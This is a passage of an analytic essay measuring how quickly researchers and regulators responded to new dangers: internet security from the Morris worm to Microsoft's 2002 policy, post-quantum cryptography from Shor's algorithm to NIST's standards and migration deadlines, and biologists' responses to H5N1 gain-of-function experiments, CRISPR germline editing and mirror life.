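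Gates wrote his memo more than 13 years after the Morris worm. Microsoft had sold insecure software very successfully during that time, so it had little commercial reason to change. An infected computer often does more harm to other people than to its owner, and buyers cannot easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. The worms of 2001 made large customers angry enough to complain, which gave Microsoft a reason to change that researchers' papers had not provided.

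### Counting from 1983, 1988 or 1994

Morris's 1985 report is the first specific warning about the internet's protocols, and Bellovin's paper is the first broad analysis. Either the network criteria of 1987 or Microsoft's policy of 2002 could count as the first rules or doctrine. Microsoft's policy was only one company's, but it affected far more internet users.

The date of the field's reorientation is the hardest to establish. In 1988, according to CERIAS, researchers mainly studied cryptography, formal verification and covert channels, which are hidden ways of leaking information. Spafford says that until the late 1990s many people thought security needed only careful housekeeping and was not a subject in its own right. He says someone raised this objection when he came up for tenure. He dates the first degree programme in security to 2000. A reasonable guess for the reorientation is 1998,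 though it could be wrong by several years either way.

Lags are differences between calendar years, and 1994 stands for the spread of the Web.

| Start date | First warning (1985) | Rules, military (1987) | Joint action, CERT (1988) | First analysis (1989) | Reorientation (about 1998) | Doctrine, Microsoft (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to TCP/IP (1983) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 19 |
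| Morris worm (1988) | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Spread of the Web (1994) | −9 | −7 | −6 | −5 | 4 | 8 |

Individuals and funders responded within about a year of the worm, but the field took about ten years. Nuclear strategists took only about three years to reorient after the Bravo test. They already studied war between states, and a bigger bomb made that subject more pressing, whereas security researchers had to replace their central problem in response to the internet.

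### Whether the old programme delayed the new one

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book diverted much of the research community's effort, and some of the vendors', into "blind alleys". His list includes mandatory security and its formal models, excessive documentation, and features that customers never used. He had taken part in the military programme from its early days and was one of the Orange Book's reviewers, so he is criticising work he contributed to. He later created Microsoft's process for writing more secure software, which may bias him towards that approach.

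A Naval Research Laboratory experiment showed that a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable for secure email, a task that networks would make common. Designers could make such systems usable by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes the same difficulty and adds that nobody could eliminate covert channels in practice. When specialists in finding software flaws began testing commercial products in the late 1990s, those that had passed official evaluations did no better than the rest.

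Schaefer's memoir shows how the programme became hard to change. After August 1983 its managers refused to alter the criteria, because reopening them might have delayed their adoption as a standard. Schaefer and his colleagues spent two years defending rules they knew were flawed. Evaluators then needed weeks, months or sometimes years to settle what a single requirement meant, and some companies gave up because their hardware had become obsolete in the meantime. According to an article circulated by the Information Security News mailing list in 2001, network-based computing had "doomed" the Orange Book. Its managers would have struggled to respond to that change, since they could barely revise the criteria for a single machine.

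In 1996 Bob Blakley of IBM made a broader criticism, comparing the traditional model to a fortress and arguing that it belonged to a time when computers were rare and stood alone. He repeated the argument in *The Measure of Information Security is Dollars* (Blakley), which opens with an obituary for the model. The model depends on secret keys and passwords, a policy stating who may do what, and the integrity of the machine that enforces that policy. All three are difficult to maintain on millions of connected machines run by ordinary users.

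Blakley also admits that researchers had no workable technical alternative. A defender of the old programme can say that researchers would therefore have gained little by dropping it sooner. A critic can answer that they had no alternative because hardly anyone had funded the search for one.

If the programme held researchers back, people outside it should have responded sooner than people inside, and to a large extent they did. Morris and Bellovin worked at a telephone company's laboratory, and system administrators did much of the early practical work. But the two groups were not completely separate. The NSA, which ran the Orange Book programme, also paid for Spafford's first system for detecting intruders. The demand for complete security persisted after the Orange Book had lost its prestige among researchers. DARPA supported Spafford's work for a year after the NSA did, then stopped when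 he refused to promise to try to detect every intrusion, which he considered theoretically impossible.

Research should also have sped up as the programme faded, and it did in the late 1990s. But the Web boom brought money and attackers in the same years, so the dates cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

Defenders can also argue that the field dropped the old ideas too soon. In *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998), Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the NSA identified mandatory security as part of the "missing link" in modern systems. Their research led to SELinux, a version of Linux that limits each program to the access it needs. Spafford, who was dismissive of the Orange Book in the 1980s, now names SELinux as a proven way to limit the damage from an attack and regrets that so few people use it. Classification labels alone would not have stopped the Morris worm, because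 it moved between machines whose users had the same standing. The strict internal separation that the Orange Book required at B2 and above might have contained it better. Schaefer believes this separation would have blocked whole classes of later attacks.

Even so, hardly anyone bought the high-security systems. Digital Equipment cancelled one in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM gave another away. Schaefer recalls that the testing centre could not persuade its own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use the products on its approved list. Buyers preferred convenience to the strong security researchers offered, and the same thing happened later with remedies designed for the internet.

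The best reply to the charge that researchers were slow is therefore that vendors and buyers were slower. Bellovin published defences against the TCP weakness four years after it came to light, and products were still vulnerable 12 years after that. The same pattern occurred with macro viruses. Microsoft did not attend the researchers' conferences, and having more researchers working on networks in 1985 would not have changed that.

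That reply is weaker for memory errors and the naming system. C programmers waited 26 years after Anderson's report for StackGuard, a defence they could add without rewriting their programs, though most of its ingredients had been available long before 1998. DNSSEC needed eight years of redesign after its first version. These were research and engineering problems, and progress was slow partly because few people worked on them. With so few PhDs each year and so much money going to proofs, the old programme probably delayed work on them by several years. Spafford warned in *One View of A Critical National Need* that the people who wrote the software would also be affected, since most computing students were receiving no training in security.

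## Cryptographers and quantum computers, 1994 to 2026

In November 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor presented an algorithm that would break the most widely used public-key cryptography if run on a large enough quantum computer. Nobody knew how to build a quantum computer then, and by December 2026 nobody had built one large enough to run the algorithm on real keys. Cryptographers have therefore had more than thirty years to prepare, compared with the roughly three years nuclear strategists had between a workable hydrogen bomb design and the Bravo test.

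### What Shor proved

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line, and lets anyone check who signed a message. Each user publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. In the RSA system, the public key includes the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve systems depend on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. In its simplest form, the problem is to find the exponent k, given g, a prime p, and the remainder when g^k is divided by p.

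On ordinary computers, the known methods for factoring and for computing discrete logarithms slow down so sharply as the numbers grow that users can stay safe by lengthening their keys. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives quantum methods whose number of steps grows only as a power of the number of digits, so longer keys offer little protection against them.

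To factor N, choose a number a that shares no factor with it, and divide a, a², a³ and so on by N. The remainders eventually repeat, with some period r. If r is even, then

a^r − 1 = (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1)

is a multiple of N, and each bracket usually shares a factor with N. If not, another choice of a will probably work. With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r is 4. The brackets are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a large N, an ordinary computer has no fast way to find r. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many exponents at once, and a further step, the quantum Fourier transform, makes most of the wrong answers cancel.

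Shor warned that quantum states are easily disturbed and hard to control precisely, and that both problems get worse as the machine grows. By 1996 he and others had shown that a quantum computer could, in principle, correct its own errors, so 1996 is a reasonable date for feasibility in theory. There has been no public demonstration. The first warning had no lag, since Shor named RSA in his paper as a system that depended on the problem he had solved.

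### Thirty years to a standard

Cryptographers already had schemes that Shor's algorithm did not break. In 1978, Robert McEliece had published an encryption system based on error-correcting codes. Ralph Merkle's signature system of 1979 relied only on a hash function, which turns a message into a short fingerprint. The organisers of the first workshop on post-quantum cryptography, PQCrypto (2006), listed both among four systems that they believed quantum computers could not break, and asked how secure and efficient each one was.

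That workshop met in Leuven, Belgium, in May 2006, eleven and a half years after Shor's talk. Its opening lecture was "Can quantum computers be built?" The Lorentz Center's *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Algorithms* credits the meeting with starting a research community, which held three more conferences by the end of 2011. "Post-quantum" cryptography runs on ordinary computers but is meant to resist attacks by quantum ones.

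Meanwhile the NSA was urging users to adopt elliptic curves, which Shor's method also breaks. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts that the agency left RSA out of its recommended algorithms in 2005. Companies and government offices switched to elliptic curves so slowly that in 2010 it allowed RSA again for a transition period. In August 2015 it advised anyone who had not yet switched to save the money for quantum-resistant algorithms, although no standards for these existed.

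The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for civilian US agencies, asked for candidate quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016. It ran the selection in public rounds so that researchers anywhere could try to break the entries. In August 2024 it issued three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The first two depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA uses hash functions, as Merkle's system did.

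### How large a machine an attacker needs

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which make frequent errors. Engineers therefore plan to build each reliable "logical" qubit out of many physical ones. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes an influential estimate by Gidney and Ekerå that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 6,200 logical qubits, or 20 million physical ones. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, May 2025) lowered the estimate to less than a million physical qubits running for under a week.

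Lower figures depend on hardware that may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, which would run for nearly a month and have to connect each qubit to ten others instead of the usual four. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) describes a design that needs about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, but it assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never occurs.

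Each of these estimates is a single figure for a very uncertain quantity. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculated the requirement using error rates from real superconducting machines. The median was about 4.6 times higher than the conventional figure, and the 90 percent interval spanned a factor of about forty. A planner who takes the lowest estimate at face value may therefore expect the machine too soon. However, Gidney's twentyfold reduction came from better methods, not better hardware, so the date could move closer without anyone building a larger computer.

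### Deadlines and progress

In October 2026, NIST finished its plan for retiring quantum-vulnerable algorithms. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST standards will discourage their use after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Federal agencies must protect their most sensitive systems sooner, by the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. Under a separate NSA rule, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

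Other governments have chosen similar dates. Britain wants large organisations to have a plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2028, finish their most urgent work by 2031 and complete the move by 2035, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* reports. Under the European Union's roadmap, member states should start migrating by the end of 2026 and protect critical infrastructure by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption*. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have set themselves a deadline of 2029.

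Web encryption has moved fastest. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported in *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) that over 35 percent of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* puts the company's figure for December 2026 at 73 percent. A few browser makers and network companies can switch millions of users with an update, which avoids the coordination problem that slowed some earlier internet security fixes. These figures do not cover authentication, where Cloudflare began its main push in 2025.

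Progress is less visible elsewhere. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), government auditors found in October 2026 that US agencies had not prepared adequately and had not, for example, fully identified their vulnerable systems.

### Mosca's inequality

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists. For this reason Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems for long-term secrets should move earliest. The rule that carries his name uses three numbers. Data must stay secret for x years, migration will take y years, and a capable machine will arrive in z years. Protection fails if

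x + y > z

The last message under the old system goes out y years from now and must stay secret for another x years. If a quantum computer that can break the system arrives before then, in year z, an attacker who kept a copy can read the message too early. The same is true of every message sent after year z − x, so the attacker can read x + y − z years' worth of messages while they still need protection.

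Suppose an organisation finishes migrating four years after the end of 2026, in time for the 2030 deadline. The quantum computer's arrival date is a guess. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and others think it could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives a range of five to twenty years. The table shows x + y − z, and a positive number means protection fails.

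| Data must stay secret for | Machine in 2029 (z = 3) | Machine in 2036 (z = 10) | Machine in 2046 (z = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | −5 | −15 |
| 10 years | 11 | 4 | −6 |
| 25 years | 26 | 19 | 9 |

Finishing in 2035 instead would add five to every figure. For secrets that must last 25 years, x alone exceeds z in every column, so even an instant migration would come too late for some messages. Most signatures are less urgent because they only have to be secure when somebody checks them, and a forger gains nothing by recording them early. This is a good reason to replace key agreement first.

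Whether a migration protects secrets depends on when it ends, how long the secrets must last and when a quantum computer can break the old encryption, not on how long ago Shor made his discovery. Counting from 1994, a migration that ends in 2035 takes 41 years, but it would still protect secrets that must last ten years if the machine arrives in 2046. A field that replaced everything within five years of a discovery would look far more responsive, yet it would fail to protect the same secrets if the machine came in year eight, because secrets encrypted just before the replacement was finished would have to last until year 15.

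The next table applies the same contrast to the response lags, in calendar years. The last two rows count from invented arrival dates.

| Start date | First workshop (2006) | NSA announcement (2015) | NIST's call (2016) | First standards (2024) | Sensitive US systems, key agreement (2030) | Whole federal migration (2035) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's algorithm (1994) | 12 | 21 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 41 |
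| Capable machine in 2029 | −23 | −14 | −13 | −5 | 1 | 6 |
| Capable machine in 2040 | −34 | −25 | −24 | −16 | −10 | −5 |

The table has no column for reorientation because much of cryptography never depended on factoring or discrete logarithms. NIST believes its approved symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a secret key, are still strong enough at the usual key lengths.

Mosca's inequality cannot be used to determine whether cryptographers are late, because nobody knows z. It also assumes that the new system is secure. An organisation could make y very small by adopting a new scheme quickly, but its data would still be exposed if someone broke that scheme the following year.

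### How SIKE failed

One candidate in NIST's process, SIKE, was based on SIDH, a 2011 design by David Jao and Luca De Feo. In SIDH, two users each apply a secret map, called an isogeny, to an elliptic curve and exchange the results. They also exchange the images of certain points on the curve, so that both can compute the same secret. The best general attacks took time that grew exponentially with key size, even on a quantum computer. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round.

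*An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 30 July 2022) showed that the extra points reveal enough to recover the secret. Their program broke SIKE's lowest security level in about ten minutes on one core of an ordinary processor. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the higher levels. Anybody with a computer could now break SIKE, whereas breaking RSA would take a future quantum computer, so an organisation that had switched from RSA to SIKE would have made itself less secure.

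SIDH, on which SIKE was based, had survived for eleven years when it was broken in July 2022. If NIST had standardised SIKE before then, manufacturers would have been building a broken scheme into their products. The long evaluation avoided this, but the break came so late that a few more years of review could not have guaranteed that the flaw would be found in time.

A later example is HAWK, one of nine candidates that NIST advanced in May 2026 in its search for additional signature standards (The Hacker News, 2026). Two researchers had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make its keys much easier to recover, but they had no attack. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic researchers had used an AI model to find the symmetry, and that this significantly weakened the scheme. No production system used HAWK.

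Evaluation continues after standardisation. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A group of independent cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, much more than earlier attacks need, but they expected the attack to be improved. They still recommended continuing the migration, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the systems now in use.

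### Whether cryptographers lost a decade

The complaint that cryptographers wasted ten years or more applies mainly to the period before 2006. They had a proof of the danger and several possible replacements, but they held no dedicated workshop for over eleven years, and NIST issued no call for proposals for 22 years. The delay matters even if no quantum computer can break current encryption yet, because starting ten years sooner would have left far fewer messages for attackers to record and decrypt later. NIST notes that past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, which from August 2024 would mean finishing between 2034 and 2044. It concedes that the current deadlines "leave little margin".

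The usual reply is that an early standard would have locked in weaker schemes. The programme of the 2006 workshop supports this. Jintai Ding and colleagues showed how to break an encryption scheme that other researchers had proposed at a conference earlier that year. Jean-Charles Faugère and Ludovic Perret reported solving a challenge from 2003 in less than a second. ML-KEM derives from a lattice problem introduced in 2005 and made practical by a more efficient version several years later, so a standard written in 2000 could not have used either. Replacing a bad standard might have taken another decade or two.

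Waiting can produce better evidence, which is a good argument against standardising early but a much weaker one against starting research early. The evidence improves only if people spend the time attacking the candidates, and before 2006 few did. The theorem that Castryck and Decru used against SIKE dates from 1997, which suggests that the flaw went unnoticed because too few people knew both cryptography and the relevant mathematics. NIST's eight years of evaluation are therefore easier to defend than the twelve years of little research before the first workshop.

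Some early options were less risky than others. Merkle's approach needed only a secure hash function, and a slow but conservative standard based on it could have protected software updates long before 2024. For encryption, users could have combined a new scheme with RSA so that an attacker had to break both, a hybrid approach that NIST allows. If the new scheme had failed, as SIKE did, users would have lost some speed but been as well protected as before, though a future quantum computer could still have decrypted their recorded messages.

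## Biologists and three later technologies, 2011 to 2026

By 2011 biologists had a famous precedent for pausing their own research, the moratorium of 1974 and the conference of 1975. They also had institutions that Berg's generation lacked. In 2004 a National Research Council committee listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed beforehand, including any that would make a germ spread more easily. The same year, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise on such work. If precedent and institutions speed up a field's response, biologists should have reacted faster to the next dangerous technologies than they did to recombinant DNA.

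### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people and does not spread easily between them, but often kills those it infects. According to SciTechDaily, the public controversy began in November 2011, when *Science* reported that two teams had made versions that spread more easily between laboratory animals. Ron Fouchier led one team, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that the modified virus might escape from a laboratory.

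In December the NSABB asked *Nature* and *Science* to withhold details of both studies in case terrorists used them, according to KFF Health News' *Bird Flu Investigator Says Continuation Of Research Remains ‘Urgent’ Despite Moratorium*. On 20 January 2012, the researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012) reports 39 signers from around the world. The pause came about two months after the news reports, whereas Berg's group took thirteen months after Boyer's talk.

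The flu researchers also gave up less than Berg and his colleagues, who deferred experiments that nobody had done. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished theirs. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* describes an interview in which Fouchier acknowledged that he and the others who started the letter worried that a government might stop the research. Grady (2012) pointed out in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* that the only earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States was the one on recombinant DNA. That suspension had left scientists largely in charge of their own field, which probably made it an attractive model.

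*Nature* and *Science* published the two papers in full in May and June 2012, and the 60-day pause stretched to a year. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that careful reviews had taken place. The reviewers had disagreed about containment. Canada's public health agency wanted level 4, the highest, for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people, while advisers to the Dutch government still thought an enhanced form of level 3 was enough for Fouchier's laboratory. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over, saying that some countries had met its aims and others were close.

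### Five American policies in fourteen years

American officials published their first rules in March 2012, only four months after the news reports, and have been rewriting them since. The term used in most of these disputes, *gain-of-function* research, means experiments that give an organism new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
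| March 2012 | Agencies must review research they fund on a list of dangerous agents, including H5N1 |
| September 2014 | Universities must review such research too |
| October 2014 | The government pauses new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Funding resumes, with an extra review |
| May 2024 | The government combines its policies and widens them, with effect from May 2025 |
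| May 2025 | President Trump orders a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function" research and a new policy |
| July 2026 | The new policy bars federal funding for such research |

The funding pause of 2014 followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories that summer, none involving Fouchier's or Kawaoka's experiments. Officials then commissioned a study of risks and benefits, waited for the NSABB's recommendations in 2016, and issued guidance in January 2017. The pause ended that December, after 38 months. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) describes the result as one more layer of review for grants that propose making viruses more dangerous.

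The 2024 policy was barely in force, because Trump signed his order the day before it was due to take effect. Two days later the NIH stopped considering new grants for work that met the order's definition, and in June it said it would suspend existing ones, as Reason (2025) reports. The White House then missed its deadline for a replacement policy, and the replacement took more than fourteen months.

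In the replacement, the United States Government (2026) lists seven outcomes, among them making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body first reviews research that could only "potentially" produce such an outcome. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas the earlier policies relied mainly on lists of particular agents.

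Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy also gives agencies two different deadlines for explaining how it works, November 2026 and January 2027.

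The voluntary pause was quick because only a few dozen specialists had to agree, they knew which experiments they meant, and they expected to resume work in two months. Officials writing a rule have to define the dangerous experiments for thousands of laboratories, including ones that study other diseases, and the five policies are largely attempts to do so. The officials also have to decide how much risk the benefits justify, and virologists disagree about that.

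Better evidence has not settled the dispute. Regulators relaxed the recombinant DNA rules after reassuring tests on the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. No similar test can show that an altered flu virus will never escape, since the worry is about a rare accident with a virus that everyone accepts could be harmful. The Covid-19 pandemic deepened the dispute, because some people suspected that researchers had engineered the coronavirus while others thought the evidence pointed to an animal origin.

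### Gene editing before and after Napa

In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published a way to cut DNA at almost any chosen point, adapted from CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses. Other laboratories were soon using it to edit genes cheaply in many kinds of cell. The main worry was editing the human germline (eggs, sperm and early embryos), because a child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to its own children.

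Doudna and others met in Napa, California, on 24 January 2015 to discuss using CRISPR to alter the human germline. Berg and Baltimore took part, almost exactly forty years after Asilomar. In March the group published a call to discourage anyone from trying this in patients while scientists and the public discussed it, and asked for an international meeting. A separate group of scientists had just argued that nobody should edit human embryos, even for research.

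On 18 April researchers in Guangzhou published the first attempt to edit human embryos. They used embryos that could not have developed into babies, and found that the method often missed its target or cut in the wrong places. They had almost certainly done the experiments before the Napa group published its call, which would have allowed the work anyway because they did not intend to start a pregnancy.

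The international summit took place in Washington from 1 to 3 December 2015, with the American, British and Chinese science academies among its hosts. The organisers concluded that laboratory research should continue. They said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

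In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A second summit was about to open in Hong Kong, and its organisers condemned his work within days.

The 2015 statements did give scientists an agreed standard for judging He, and no rush of other births followed. Nobody can say how many researchers would have tried the same thing without the statements, since safety problems, existing laws and fear for their reputations also held people back. The statements could not stop one determined person, because they set conditions without giving anyone the power to decide whether a project met them. Publicity, a useful check during the 1974 moratorium, came too late to stop He, who announced his work only after the children had been born.

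He's case also shows that a rule achieves little without a penalty. Chinese guidelines had prohibited such pregnancies since 2003, but breaking them was not itself a crime. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), the scientists continued to hold summits until at least 2023 and eventually opposed editing the germline, which is now illegal in most countries.

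### A warning about an organism nobody can make

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, which may be useful in drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of such reversed molecules.

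Some biologists wanted to create mirror bacteria. In 2019 the National Science Foundation granted two universities nearly $4 million to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* recounts that enthusiasm faded when synthetic biologists described the goal to scientists in other fields. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* that nobody should. They released a 299-page technical report at the same time, so the main public warning and the first thorough analysis appeared together.

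*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems might barely respond to mirror bacteria, because they recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and those of mirror bacteria are reversed. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, where the immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. If mirror bacteria could also find enough food outdoors, they might spread through many ecosystems and infect people, animals and plants.

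Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They judged the technology at least a decade away, and two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and funders to say they would not pay for it. They also wanted limits on a few crucial steps towards making them, but no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs or on most research into synthetic cells.

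Critics can reasonably object that all this is inference, because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells and limit which nutrients it could use. The authors replied that many nutrients have no handedness, that common bacteria can live on these alone, and that a germ the body does not resist may not need special tools to infect it. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows how far such a bacterium would spread.

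Scientists also disagree about whether to ban work toward mirror bacteria this early. Early bans can stop useful research, but in this case the loss looks small. Mirror bacteria might be used to produce mirror drugs, but chemists can make those molecules in other ways. Experiments on how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules could test part of the argument without bringing anyone closer to making a living mirror organism.

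Discussion spread quickly after the warning. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on the risks in June 2025, and the University of Manchester and the US National Academies also held meetings. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records their workshop. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) advises the United States to work with China and other scientific powers. It argues that secrecy would fail because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that leaving rivals out could start a race.

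The first official restriction came in July 2026, nineteen months after the warning. A footnote in the American policy on gain-of-function research includes the "creation of mirror organisms" among the outcomes the government will not fund. Eleven days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. They were right that no government had published a full plan. No government had passed a law against mirror life either, and the American restriction covers only federally funded research.

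This is the clearest case so far of biologists responding before a capability exists, although it is an easy one. No company sells mirror bacteria, the expected benefits are small, and the co-authors believe that nobody is now trying to make them, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The flu researchers, by contrast, had results to publish and grants to protect. Whether the early response works will depend on what people do when mirror bacteria become feasible to make and a restriction has to stop somebody who wants to make them.

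### Asilomar fifty years later

Mirror life was on the programme of the Spirit of Asilomar, a meeting of about 300 people from six continents held at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025. The organisers tried to address criticisms of the 1975 meeting by inviting social scientists, activists, Indigenous representatives and many young researchers. The five themes were pathogens and bioweapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells and mirror life, releasing engineered organisms into the environment, and the wider future of biotechnology.

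The participants reached no single conclusion. They spent about three months drafting and revising short statements called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of the participants endorsed. One condemned biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had kept off the agenda. Others rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable and outlined ways to judge the risks of releasing engineered organisms. Two only set out the arguments for and against using genetic engineering to revive extinct species.

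One discussion about AI concerned Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had added them back and posted the new version online. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* presents this as evidence that one team's precautions will fail without shared, enforceable rules. The flu and gene-editing cases support the same conclusion.

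Cobb, a historian of genetics who attended, noticed that participants did not debate gain-of-function research, which the organisers had specifically raised, or the editing of human embryos. He suggests that their interest in commercial applications may explain the omission, as gain-of-function research has none. He concludes that people should debate a technology before companies have invested in it.

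Campaign groups objected before the meeting ended, arguing in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) that scientists must not regulate themselves and challenging the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose. Inviting more kinds of people had not satisfied them and had made agreement harder. In 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, voted on one question that their own experiments had raised, whereas the 2025 meeting had twice as many people, five themes and no decision to make by the last morning.

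### Whether precedent saved time

The table compares the lags, in months, with those for recombinant DNA. For mirror life, the starting date is December 2034, the earliest date consistent with the published estimate. Gene editing has two rows because its start date is disputable. In January 2014, researchers announced the first monkeys born from CRISPR-edited embryos. Before then, few people could have been confident that the method would work in human embryos.

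| Start date | First warning | Joint action | First official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Boyer's talk (June 1973) | −24 | 13 | 37 |
| Bird flu, news reports (Nov 2011) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gene editing, CRISPR paper (June 2012) | 31 | 33 | 42 |
| Gene editing, edited monkeys (Jan 2014) | 12 | 14 | 23 |
| Mirror life, earliest capability (Dec 2034) | −120 | −120 | −101 |

The first warnings counted here are the NSABB's request for bird flu, the Napa meeting for gene editing and the *Science* article for mirror life. The joint actions are the flu researchers' pause, the Napa group's published call and, again, the *Science* article. The first rules on gene editing date from December 2015, when Congress barred American drug regulators from considering trials with edited embryos. Other choices would change some figures greatly. If the National Research Council's 2004 list counts as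 the first warning about flu, the lag for flu is about minus seven years. A European convention on biomedicine made germline editing illegal in the first countries to ratify it when it came into force in December 1999, more than twelve years before the CRISPR paper.

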